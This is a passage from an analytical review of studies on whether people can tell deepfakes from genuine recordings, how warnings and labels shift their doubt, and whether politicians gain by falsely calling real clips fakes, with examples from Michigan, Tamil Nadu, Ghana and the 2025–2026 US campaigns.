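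Both studies forced a choice between two answers. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, let people say that they did not know. In the last of their three experiments, run in 2023, 365 Americans watched a seven-minute educational talk about viruses. Some saw the untouched recording, and others saw versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The team then asked whether the video had been digitally altered. Of those who saw the untouched recording, 14% said yes, 47% said no and 39% did not know. When both face and voice were synthetic, 54% said yes and 18% said no. In the two earlier experiments, between 10% and 14% thought the untouched video had been altered, and roughly four in ten were unsure.

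Few participants in this study firmly disbelieved the genuine recording, but few were confident in it either. Asking the question probably raised some of the doubt, since few people would wonder whether a virology lecture was genuine without being prompted. Participants who thought the video was altered also tended to find it less credible, with a correlation of −0.40. This figure combines the genuine and synthetic versions, so some of it reflects flaws that people really saw. It also doesn't establish which came first, because someone who dislikes a talk may look for signs of fakery.

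*Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (June 2026), by Amacher, Banner and colleagues at Utah Valley University, is the study closest to ordinary viewing. The researchers told 632 Americans that the study was about how people form opinions. Each person watched one video, either real or AI-generated, for or against a fictional ballot measure on housing. The researchers revealed only afterwards that the video might have been synthetic, and asked for a judgement. Among those who had seen a synthetic video, 58.7% thought it was real, 16.4% identified it as a deepfake, and the rest were unsure.

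Across the genuine and synthetic videos together, 56.5% of answers were "real" and 19.3% were "deepfake", so participants tended to believe what they saw. If random assignment showed about half of them a genuine video, these totals imply that about 22% of that half called it a deepfake. That would be slightly higher than the rate for synthetic videos, which suggests that participants could barely tell the two apart.

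Self-rated familiarity with deepfakes made almost no difference to accuracy. People who said they were "not at all familiar" with deepfakes judged their video correctly 41.9% of the time, compared with 40.5% for those who said they were "extremely familiar". Confidence also seems to have been no guide to accuracy. Amacher and colleagues say that confident viewers were the most likely to be wrong, but the figures they give for very or extremely confident viewers of synthetic videos, 58% wrong and 16% right, are practically the same as for everyone who saw one.

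| Study | Answers offered | Genuine clips judged fake | Fakes judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | AI-generated or human-made | 37% | 38% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | AI-generated or real | 36% | 43% |
| Wegmann and colleagues, last experiment | Altered, not altered or don't know | 14% | 18%, with face and voice synthetic |
| Amacher and colleagues | Five, from definitely deepfake to definitely real | About 22%, inferred | 59% |

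Much of the variation in false alarms comes from the answer choices each study offers. Participants often choose "unsure" when they can, and otherwise they have to guess. The clips also differ in length, subject and sound. The table therefore can't show whether doubt has grown. Measuring that would require showing the same genuine clips to similar people every year or two.

Footage of disasters and other emergencies is closer to the kind that people have reason to dispute. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers made 5,436 judgements of 1,812 real videos, calling them real 71.9% of the time and generated 22.8% of the time, and were uncertain about the rest. They recognised 60.3% of generated videos. Some studies find fewer errors of both kinds. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), viewers took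 15.5% of real videos for AI and 18.1% of AI videos for real. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), they accepted 26.7% of manipulated clips, and in one category they rejected only 9.6% of the genuine ones. That study calls an accepted fake a "false positive", whereas Xue and colleagues treat the fake as the thing to detect, so a reader comparing published error rates has to check which error each rate measures.

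Still pictures of faces are the clearest exception to this pattern of rough balance. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary participants spotted only 30% or 31% of synthetic faces. Their d′ was about −0.5, which means that they called real faces synthetic more often than they did synthetic ones. Even people who were exceptionally good at recognising faces scored 0.02, no better than guessing. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Diel and others that found people's detection of deepfakes no better than chance overall, although some kinds of training and assistance helped.

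### What a warning does

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published one of the first experiments on political deepfakes in 2020. They showed 2,005 British people one of three versions of BuzzFeed's deepfake of Obama, in which he seems to call Donald Trump a crude name. The full video ends by revealing that Jordan Peele is doing the voice, and the 4-second and 26-second cuts leave this out. The cuts fooled no more people than the full video did, with about 15% to 17% of each group believing that Obama had used the insult. But 35% of those who saw the short cut and 37% of those who saw the longer one answered "don't know", compared with 28% of those who saw the full video.

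This experiment, often taken as evidence that deepfakes spread doubt, measured only doubt about a forgery, which is justified. It also had no comparison group that saw no deepfake.

Ternovski and colleagues tested genuine footage in two experiments in 2020. In one, 1,396 Americans watched a fictional politician promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording of an actor, and the other half saw a version with a swapped face. Half of each group also saw a notice above the clip warning that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to 3.

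The warning raised the average rating of the forged clip by 0.5 points and that of the real clip by 0.73. It made people more suspicious, if anything more so of the real clip, but no better at telling the two apart. In the terms of the earlier example, c fell and d′ did not change.

The other experiment used a real politician, Mitt Romney, a Republican who had promised in a 2002 televised debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Ternovski and colleagues showed the authentic clip to 1,925 people who knew his party. The share who agreed that it was a deepfake was 24% without a warning and 35% with one. The average rating rose by only 0.26 points, but participants who had seen the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

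Ternovski and colleagues caution that they tested one alarmist message and that other ways of informing people may work better. The position of the message also matters, because a reader who sees a notice about deepfakes directly above a clip could sensibly take it as a hint about that clip. The experiments therefore show what happens when someone raises the subject at the moment of viewing, but they are weaker evidence that a news story read last month makes people doubt what they see today. Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how long the effect lasts.

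Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, got a more complicated result. In an experiment they ran in 2023, 275 Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others a face swap. Before the clip, they read no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific one saying that this video had been identified as a deepfake. They then rated Carter's guilt and the video's fakeness, again from −3 to 3. These were the average ratings of the real recording:

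| Warning before the real video | Carter is guilty | The video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| General | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Specific, and false | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The general warning made people less sure that Carter was guilty, but no more likely to think the video was fake. This conflicts with Ternovski and colleagues' findings. Groups of about 40 people are small, but even the upper end of Clark and Lewandowsky's margin of error is below the effects in both earlier experiments, so chance is not an obvious explanation. Neither pair of experiments shows why the results differ.

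Clark and Lewandowsky interpret their result as a sign of generalised uncertainty and recommend against general warnings. The participants' response may also have been reasonable, because on Fallis's account a filmed confession is weaker evidence once software can fabricate one. Whether they overreacted depends on how common such forgeries are, and the experiment can't settle that. Either way, a guilty official benefits, because viewers who would never call the tape fake are less willing to act on it.

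The false specific warning made people more likely to believe that the real recording was a deepfake. Without a warning, 90% judged Carter guilty based on the video, and with the false one, 66% did. But a similar experiment in Britain in 2024, in which 223 people took part and the video showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, found no reliable effect. Of those who saw the genuine confession, 79% believed it after reading that it was a deepfake, compared with 83% of those who read nothing. A false label can therefore make people doubt a real recording, but not reliably, and most viewers in both experiments believed what they had seen.

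Warnings about actual forgeries have a similar weakness. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, even people who accepted that a confession was fake tended to think the person was guilty because of it. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes two more experiments in which a specific warning only partly undid the effect of a fake accusation. A general warning can make a genuine recording less persuasive, and a forgery can still influence people after a correct, specific warning.

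Labels can also affect how people judge material that the labels don't describe. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and others in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims that accompanied the images. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with generated images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. People seem to have taken the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, though it describes only where the picture came from.

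Teaching people to spot deepfakes may work better than labeling suspect videos. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot deepfakes of politicians. This improvement is useful only if people don't also mistake more genuine recordings for fakes. The experiment in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* suggests that people who have been told a video is suspect can't simply find the flaws by looking closer. They have to trust whoever issued the label, and they may dismiss it as politically motivated.

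Viewers' politics affect what they doubt, even when no one has warned them about deepfakes. In autumn 2020, researchers tested how 5,724 Americans responded to deepfakes and other reports of scandals. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, people more readily doubted a scandal that hurt their own party, regardless of the evidence for it. A supporter who wants to disbelieve a recording may therefore do so without ever having heard of deepfakes.

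### Does doubt about pictures spread to the news?

Vaccari and Chadwick also asked about trust in news on social media. People who were unsure about the Obama clip trusted that news less, and from this Vaccari and Chadwick inferred that deceptive deepfakes lower trust by creating uncertainty. This indirect effect was only 0.015 of a point on a question with four possible answers. The deceptive clips had no other effect on trust.

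Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested the idea on readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily, in February and March 2025. They recruited 17,199 readers through emails and pop-up windows and randomly assigned each to one of two quizzes. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The other used similar photographs and asked where they had been taken. Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz and 88% on the other, so most people who took the AI quiz learned that they were bad at spotting AI-generated pictures.

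Their concern about misinformation rose substantially, by 0.3 standard deviations. Trust in the news fell by much less: 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and 0.05 in a July 2026 presentation of the work (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026). Trust fell in social media platforms, public broadcasters and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, but readers' trust in the newspaper was about 2.9 on a scale that ended at 3, and it dropped by 0.02.

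In the three days after the quiz, readers who had struggled with AI pictures visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the others. The difference shrank over the next two weeks. After five months, about 97% of those who had struggled still subscribed, compared with about 96% of the other group, so their cancellation rate was roughly a third lower. Most of the extra reading came from people who already read a lot, and light readers did not change their habits.

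Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate reports, and AI forgery makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can limit the damage. Readers may then trust it a little less and still need it more, because other sources have become even less reliable.

This result may not apply to other audiences or to video. About 94% of the quiz-takers were subscribers and nearly half were over 60, so they already trusted the newspaper and had little trust in TikTok or X to lose. They saw only still pictures. A follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. If that survey is right, a single lesson in how hard it is to spot AI pictures does no lasting harm to trust. But most people hear about deepfakes repeatedly, and this experiment did not test repeated exposure.

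The model also implies that doubt would further disadvantage people who have only phone footage to back up their word, since they would have to persuade an editor before they could persuade the public.

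## Does falsely calling a recording a deepfake protect a politician?

A politician does not necessarily gain by calling a genuine clip fake, even though people doubt many genuine clips. To test this, researchers show people a real scandal with an invented reply from the politician, then ask what they think of that politician. False denials modestly reduced the damage from written reports, but the results for video conflict. Three of four video tests in 2021 and 2022 found no reliable gain, and the other found a small one. An experiment in 2024 found a large gain, but it compared denying with apologising, and an apology can also do damage.

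### Real scandals and invented replies

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which a politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The politician was randomly chosen from Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, both Democrats, and Tim James and Todd Akin, both Republicans. To avoid influencing anyone's vote, the researchers used only politicians who were neither in office nor running for it. Most participants read a written report, but in two of the experiments about half watched a clip of roughly ten seconds and the rest read a transcript of it.

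The team then wrote replies for the politician, modelled on real politicians' statements. One version used informational uncertainty, which claims that nobody can know what is true any more. The other used oppositional rallying, which blames opponents for the story and calls on supporters to unite. The politician called the story false and misleading if it was a written report, and a deepfake if it was a video. A comparison group saw no reply, as if the politician had decided to wait for the scandal to pass.

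Participants then said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate to them. To combine the four answers, Schiff and colleagues converted each to a standardised score:

z = (answer − average answer) / standard deviation

Suppose the average answer to "I would support the politician" is 2.6 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, is 1.2. Someone who answers 4 is then (4 − 2.6) / 1.2 = 1.17 standard deviations above the average. A denial that raises the average answer by 0.24 points raises support by 0.24 / 1.2 = 0.2 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move a typical participant from the middle of the comparison group to above about 58% of it. Political psychologists often call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium.

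### Denying a written report

When scandals were presented in text, informational uncertainty raised support for politicians by 0.17 standard deviations and oppositional rallying raised it by 0.21, across the four experiments that compared a denial with silence. The gain was statistically significant in seven of the eight separate tests. The exception was informational uncertainty in spring 2021, which raised support by 0.08.

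In February 2021, 44% of people who read only the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. In November 2022, the figures were 58% without a denial and about 49% with one.

Schiff and colleagues had expected informational uncertainty to work mainly on independents, and oppositional rallying mainly on the politician's own party. Both strategies worked more widely than that. Oppositional rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. But an average can rise because people start to support a politician or because they stop objecting, and these have different consequences at an election. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*, the team's online supplement, includes the full spread of answers. These are the shares for written scandals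 in November 2022:

| Participants | Would support, after silence | After uncertainty | After rallying | Would not support, after silence | After uncertainty | After rallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's party | 23% | 40% | 36% | 33% | 21% | 16% |
| Independents | 11% | 13% | 14% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Other party | 3% | 6% | 4% | 87% | 82% | 86% |

The denial won back many people in the politician's own party. Independents mostly moved from opposition to neutrality, and few became supporters. Members of the other party still overwhelmingly refused to support the politician, though fewer refused strongly. A denial would therefore help a politician who depends on loyal voters more than one who needs to persuade independents.

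Loyal voters may be receptive to a false deepfake claim, since a 2020 experiment that WashU reported found people more willing to doubt scandals that hurt their own party.

### Denying a video

In February 2021, neither reply helped a politician whom participants had seen on video. The team repeated the experiment in November 2022 with 4,432 new participants. Informational uncertainty again made no reliable difference, but oppositional rallying raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues conclude that deepfake claims are generally unpersuasive, and suggest that exposing misconduct with video where possible would help hold politicians to account.

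Their 2022 figures also allow a less reassuring reading. The supplement also scores support without the question about donating, since few people would give money to any of these politicians. On that scale, informational uncertainty raised support after a video by 0.06, with a margin of error of about −0.04 to 0.17, so the test didn't rule out a gain as large as the average one for written reports. Oppositional rallying raised support by 0.15. The difference between the two strategies could be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that one works against video and the other doesn't.

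Schiff and colleagues had planned to combine the two denials but separated them after reviewers asked for more clarity. When combined, the 2022 deepfake claims had a reliable effect, raising support by 0.11, a little under half the 0.23 increase from denials of the written version.

It is unclear why the claims worked better in 2022 than in 2021. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments, which may have made a deepfake claim more plausible. The second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger. Only 44% of participants passed both attention checks in 2021, compared with 96% in 2022, when the team used a different survey company. People who barely watched a clip are unlikely to react to a claim about it, although the 2021 participants did react to denials of written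 reports.

In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (May 2024), the team suggests that false claims about video may work better as awareness of deepfakes grows. This fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that public education feeds the liar's dividend. The team's own data on awareness are mixed, however. People who said a denial had raised their support for a politician were more worried about fake news than others, and more confident they could spot it. But among members of the other party, oppositional rallying worked better on people less familiar with deepfakes.

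Another weakness of the comparison between text and video is that the politicians' replies were worded differently, which may explain part of the difference in results. A politician responding to a written report only had to say that the story was untrue, but one responding to a video had to say that somebody had fabricated it, which is a bigger accusation. Video is also stronger evidence to begin with, whereas many participants doubted the written reports before any politician denied them.

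### Did people believe the denials?

In the last experiment, in November 2022, 44% of those who read a written report without a reply agreed that the politician "really said" the offensive words. The figure was 36% among those who also read a denial that used informational uncertainty, and 35% among those who read one that used oppositional rallying. More people were unsure after a denial than without one.

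The three earlier experiments that compared denial with silence found no reliable change in belief. In them, Schiff and colleagues asked participants whether they believed "the story about the politician", which could have meant either the scandal or the politician's claim that it was false. Answers from spring 2021 suggest that the question confused people, because those who believed the denial were no less likely than others to say they believed the scandal. With the clearer question in 2022, people who believed the denial were less likely to believe the scandal. The 2022 result is therefore probably the better guide, but it covers only written reports and rests on one experiment.

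A denial might also help a politician without changing what people believe. It may suggest that the politician is strong and intends to stay in office, or that they share voters' distrust of the press. The experiments did not separate these effects from the effect of changing beliefs. In spring 2021, 42% of participants who believed the denial said it had affected their support, but so did 8% of those who did not believe it.

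False denials had no reliable effect on trust in the media compared with silence, whether the scandal was presented in text or on video. Trust may have had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Participants also saw only one denial, and the repeated denials politicians make might have a larger effect.

### Does talk of fakes add anything to a plain denial?

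Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed. The benefit from a denial counts as a liar's dividend only if the existence of fakes contributes to it, so the most informative test compares a claim of misinformation with an ordinary denial such as "I didn't do it".

Schiff and colleagues made this comparison in October 2021 with 2,996 people, who read written reports. Participants then read a reply that used informational uncertainty, a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation, or an apology based on a real one by Murtha.

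The claim of misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also produced 0.06 more than the plain denial, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the plain denial's slight advantage over the apology. From the reported figures, the true advantage of claiming misinformation over a plain denial could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.15. The claim also reduced belief in the scandal by 0.08 more than the plain denial did, a difference just short of statistical significance.

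The experiment leaves a serious gap in the evidence for the liar's dividend. For written reports, it does not rule out the possibility that the existence of fakes gives politicians no advantage beyond what ordinary lying would. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may instead work better now because voters already have fakes in mind. To test that, they would have needed results from the same experiment before the public had heard of deepfakes.

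If a false deepfake claim protects a politician better than a plain denial does, the difference should be largest for video, because someone shown on film can't easily say "I didn't do it" without explaining where the film came from. A deepfake claim offers that explanation. But Schiff and colleagues tested plain denials only as a response to written reports.

### Denial and apology in a German experiment

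Grohmann and colleagues thought it was too soon to conclude that deepfake claims fail against video. In early 2024 they showed people in Germany one of two genuine clips of American politicians slurring their words and pausing while speaking. One was the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and the other was a Democratic member of Connecticut's. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented reply in which the politician either apologised or cast doubt on the clip by calling it a deepfake.

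The team excluded 44 people for careless answers. The remaining 182 had an average age of 30, and 63% were students. Participants rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7 on five scales, such as incompetent to competent. They also rated whether they thought the video was technically manipulated, from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

| Clip | Leadership after apology | Leadership after deepfake claim | Manipulation after apology | Manipulation after deepfake claim |
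|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Republican | 2.97 | 4.39 | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Connecticut Democrat | 3.01 | 4.07 | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by about 1.2 points on average, or roughly one standard deviation. That difference is far too large to be chance, even with 182 people. It is about ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found for written reports.

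But it combines two effects. If D is the politician's rating after a denial, A the rating after an apology and S the rating after silence, then

D − A = (D − S) + (S − A)

In Grohmann and colleagues' experiment, a politician scored 1.2 points higher after denying the clip than after confessing. That gap combines what the politician gains by denying instead of staying silent and what they lose by confessing instead of staying silent. The experiment can't separate the two because no one saw the clip without a reply. If a silent politician would have scored 3.2, most of the gap came from the denial, but if they would have scored 4.0, most of it came from avoiding a confession.

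Confession may account for much of it. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms that they were unfit to do their job, and participants were rating that kind of fitness. An apology for an offensive remark, as in the American experiments, can at least show remorse. In those experiments, denial beat silence by about 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations and apology by 0.10, so apologising may have worked slightly better than saying nothing. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples and months.

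Grohmann and colleagues also examined how much of the effect came from people thinking the video was fake. The deepfake claim raised the manipulation score by 0.94, and each extra point on that score was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying these gives about 0.20, or a sixth of the total gain of 1.22. The remaining five-sixths came from something else, such as the damage done by the apology. This calculation may understate the role of belief, because the team measured belief with a single question. It also assumes that doubt about the clip improves the politician's rating, but people who like a politician may be more willing to doubt the clip.

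The manipulation scores nevertheless show that the claim affected whether people thought the video was real. After the deepfake claim, participants leaned towards thinking the Texas clip was manipulated and were about undecided on the Connecticut one. They were also undecided on the Texas clip after an apology in which the politician accepted that it was real. Some of this doubt probably arose because the team defined deepfakes for participants just before asking whether the clips were manipulated. If many people were already unsure, the politician may not have needed to convince anyone.

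### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement is between experiments that did not test the same thing:

| Experiment | Evidence | Denial compared with | Change in the politician's rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021–2022 | Written report | Silence | 0.17 or 0.21 |
| Schiff and colleagues, October 2021 | Written report | Apology | 0.10 |
| Schiff and colleagues, February 2021 | Video | Silence | No reliable change |
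| Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | Video | Silence | No reliable change, or 0.14 with rallying |
| Grohmann and colleagues, early 2024 | Video | Apology | About 1.0 |

The two teams never made the same comparison for video, so the apology is the most likely source of much of the gap, though other differences may have contributed.

Familiarity is one of them. Grohmann and colleagues point out that participants in the American study found half the clips somewhat familiar. People tend to believe things they have encountered before, and someone who remembers a politician making a remark will not easily accept that a computer invented it. The German participants were unlikely to know the politicians or the incidents, had no party loyalty to either politician, and could not vote for them. This removes one source of bias but makes the experiment weak evidence of how a politician's own electorate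 would react, since those voters have reasons to want a denial to be true or false.

The type of evidence also mattered. If a clip of an offensive remark is real, it is enough to show what the politician said. Slurred speech is ambiguous even in a real clip, because illness, tiredness or a bad recording can cause it. A viewer who isn't sure what a clip shows doesn't have to change their mind as much to accept that it is fake.

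The date may matter as well, because forgery became much easier between the two sets of experiments. Schiff and colleagues last tested video in November 2022, shortly before VALL-E appeared. By early 2024, a claim that a clip was fake was easier to believe. But the German experiment also used a different comparison, different scandals and different participants, so it cannot isolate the effect of time. Doing so would require showing the American clips to a similar sample again, with silence, an apology and a plain denial as alternatives to the deepfake claim. Grohmann and colleagues knew of only one earlier set of experiments on whether this kind of lie benefits politicians.

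### When someone else calls the video fake

Someone other than the person in a recording can falsely call it a deepfake. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested false accusations presented as fact-checks. The researchers showed 788 Dutch people a genuine, little-known video of Frans Timmermans, then the European Commission's climate chief, talking about the European Union's Green Deal. Some then read an invented fact-check that said the video contained inaccurate claims, and others read one that called it a deepfake made by the climate lobby.

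The experiment measured how far a false label can discredit a genuine video. It did not measure a liar's dividend, because Timmermans was not trying to escape a scandal. In a pilot test with 108 people, the video's credibility on a seven-point scale was 4.37 without a label, 3.84 when labelled inaccurate and 3.78 when labelled a deepfake. Both labels also made the video less credible in the main experiment, by similar amounts.

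Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it did as much damage. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that any accusation may prompt people to look at a video more critically, even if they doubt the accusation. As in the American comparison with a plain denial, alleging fakery had no clear advantage over a simpler lie. But a politician caught on camera has fewer options, because saying that a video contains inaccurate claims doesn't rebut a recording of the politician's own words.

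The labels reduced trust in the video more among people who thought climate change was urgent, and who were therefore likelier to agree with Timmermans. Those who disagreed with him may have doubted the video already. Neither label changed support for the Green Deal, immediately or three days later, so people can evidently lose confidence in a clip without changing their opinion about its subject. Views on climate policy are probably harder to shift than views of an unfamiliar politician, so the result does not rule out an effect on a politician's reputation.

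After three days, people who had read either fact-check still found the video less credible than people who had never read one. None of the other experiments measured whether doubt about a recording lasts, and three days is a short time in politics. The exact size of the deepfake label's effect is uncertain. Three groups had watched the video without any label at the first stage and should have rated it about equally, but two of them differed reliably. The deepfake label clearly lowered ratings compared with two of these groups but not the third. The effect is probably real, since the accusation of inaccuracy clearly lowered ratings compared with all three.

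### Can a fact-check undo the gain?

In the spring 2021 experiment, Schiff and colleagues gave some participants a written account of a scandal, a denial that used informational uncertainty, and then a short statement from an invented non-partisan fact-checker. The fact-checker said that the politician disputed the story but had made the remarks as reported. Compared with when the politician stayed silent, support was 0.08 standard deviations higher among participants who read the denial without the fact-check, and 0.01 lower among those who read both.

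The team takes this as evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend. The result is encouraging, but there was little dividend to eliminate, because this was the one test in which denying a written report produced no reliable gain. The difference between denial with and without the fact-check is also borderline. A better test would use a denial that had clearly worked on its own.

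Participants also read the fact-check because it was in front of them. Fewer than 2% followed the links the team offered at the end to advice on spotting fake news and deepfakes. Outside an experiment, a fact-check may arrive days after the denial and reach fewer people. The politician may respond with another denial, and someone may publish a fake fact-check of the kind that Hameleers and Marquart used.

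### What the experiments leave out

All of the experiments on scandals measured opinion once, within minutes of a single denial. The typical participant in the American experiment of February 2021 spent less than four minutes on the whole survey. Participants learned of the scandal and the denial almost together, whereas real scandals usually have time to spread before the politician replies. Schiff and colleagues think this could make the effects they measured larger than those in real life, but they also note that a late denial might work better if people have begun to forget the original report.

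Except for those who read the fact-check, participants heard from no opponent, witness or journalist who could contradict the denial. They did not have to vote, and saying on a survey that they no longer opposed a politician had no consequences for them. The support scale also included a question about donating, and denials had the least effect on that question.

Repeating the claim could make it protect a politician more or less. Grohmann and colleagues ask whether repeated claims keep helping the politician or whether people eventually stop believing them and the politician starts to lose. The claims might stop working because a denial carries no information once every guilty person issues one. Loyal supporters may not reason like this, and if they hear often enough that recordings are fake, they may start dismissing recordings before the politician denies them.

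The scandals were also mild. Schiff and colleagues used offensive remarks by former politicians, and Grohmann and colleagues used apparent drunkenness. A recording of bribery or violence might make people demand better proof before they accept a denial, or give loyal voters a stronger reason to accept one. An active politician has more devoted supporters and more determined enemies than a retired one, so a denial might win back more support or change almost no one's mind.

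The experiments assigned denials at random, but a real politician can choose when to deny a recording. A careful liar would call a blurred clip from a private room a deepfake, but apologise for a speech that several television crews had filmed. The average effect in the experiments may therefore understate what such a liar could gain.

None of the three teams tested an audio-only recording. This omission matters because leaked phone calls are easy to forge and hard to check.

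## How have politicians used the claim that a recording is fake?

In the experiments on scandals, the researchers knew that every denial was false. In an election, a claim that a recording is a deepfake may be true, false or impossible to settle, and voters hear it before anyone has checked. This section therefore groups the cases by what investigators later established about each recording.

### Denials that the evidence contradicted

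Politicians were calling recordings fake before most people had heard of deepfakes. In December 2016 and January 2017, a Detroit news site published recordings of a man mocking people with disabilities and comparing Black people to chimpanzees. The voice sounded like Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan. Fouts called the tapes phony and engineered and refused to resign, although audio experts judged the voice to be his. He won another term in 2019. Bridge Michigan, a state news site, concluded that "authentic evidence no longer automatically compels agreement". His victory is weak evidence for that, because he had been mayor since 2007 and the vote came almost three years after the tapes.

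In April 2023, opponents of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, publicised two audio clips in what seemed to be his voice. In the shorter one, the speaker alleges that the chief minister's son and son-in-law had amassed 300 billion rupees, about $3.6 billion. In the longer one, the speaker praises the rival Bharatiya Janata Party for keeping its organisation separate from its government. Thiaga Rajan said that both were fabricated and that software could now produce such clips. The news site Rest of World asked independent experts to test them. They judged the longer clip authentic but could not determine whether the shorter, noisier one was. In May the chief minister moved Thiaga Rajan from finance to information technology.

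If someone calls two clips fake and one turns out to be real, their denial of the other becomes less credible, but the other could still be fake. A forger who has one real recording has good reason to release a fake alongside it, because the real one makes the fake more believable.

A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana's 2024 election claimed that a recording of his own campaign speech had been doctored. The recording was authentic, according to the human rights group WITNESS in its *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2026). The board reviews Meta's content decisions. A campaign speech seems a poor choice for this tactic because anyone in the audience could have made a second recording.

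Donald Trump used the claim when he seemed to have little to hide. On 1 September 2025, an Instagram account posted a video of someone throwing a black bag out of a second-floor window of the White House. The next day, an official told Time magazine that a contractor had been doing "regular maintenance" while the president was away. Hours later a reporter showed Trump the clip, and he called it "probably AI-generated". He reasoned that the windows are armoured and do not open, according to *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (Bennett, 2025). The official's statement contradicts his claim, and the building was being renovated at the time.

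Smith (2025) reported in *Trump says the video of garbage bags dropped out of a White* that Trump then added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI". That is a fair description of the liar's dividend, but the window video is a poor example of it. The footage embarrassed nobody until the president and his staff disagreed about it, and Trump may simply have been mistaken in believing that the windows were sealed. The incident does show how little thought it now takes to claim that a video is a deepfake. Trump has since made a similar suggestion about wartime images from Iran, where far more was at stake.

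### A congressman and a mailbox

The clearest example from the 2026 midterm campaign involves Randy Fine, a Republican congressman from Florida. On 16 August, two days before his primary, a doorbell camera in Ormond Beach filmed a bearded man in Fine's campaign clothing waiting on a porch with a flyer and flipping through the letters in the householder's mailbox. Dan Bilzerian, one of Fine's opponents, posted the video the next day and called the man's actions a felony. The man does not appear to take anything, so he probably broke no law.

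Fine's office confirmed to the celebrity news site TMZ that he was the man in the video. When a TMZ reporter asked him about it in person on 31 August, Fine questioned whether the footage was authentic, said he did not remember the incident, and claimed his staff had said only that the man looked like him, according to TMZ's *Rep. Randy Fine Refuses to Admit To Video Allegedly Showing Him Looking* (2026). He added that dozens of fake videos of him had circulated late in the race. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Rep Cornered on Creepy Mailbox Video* (2026) reports that when the reporter said the clip did not look AI-generated, Fine replied, "I'm not saying it is, I'm saying I don't remember doing that".

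Fine suggested that the video might be a deepfake, conceded that it might be real, and relied on his own memory, which nobody can check. This resembles the informational uncertainty that Schiff and colleagues tested. It is safer than a flat denial because no later discovery can prove it false.

The fact-checking site Lead Stories had already looked into the clip, mostly without software. Payne (2026), in *What We Know About Ring Video Showing Man Looking Through Mailbox*, compared it with a video that Fine's campaign posted on 18 August, in which he wears the same shirt and cap. Payne also obtained the police report. It names Fine, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the householder had identified the man herself and told the police. A city spokeswoman said that no authority had confirmed the identification, and the householder did not want to press charges. The matching clothes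 and the office's first statement still make it very likely that the video is genuine.

Fine won the primary with 58% of the vote on 18 August, nearly two weeks before he questioned the video, so the denial cannot have helped him win.

### Denials that held up

Some politicians who call a recording fake are telling the truth. In March 2025, a clip spread in which a voice like Vice-President JD Vance's complained that Elon Musk was "cosplaying as this great American leader". It drew millions of views on TikTok, Reddit and X. Vance called it "a fake AI-generated clip", according to The Deep Dive's *Is There Trouble Brewing Between JD Vance and Elon Musk?*

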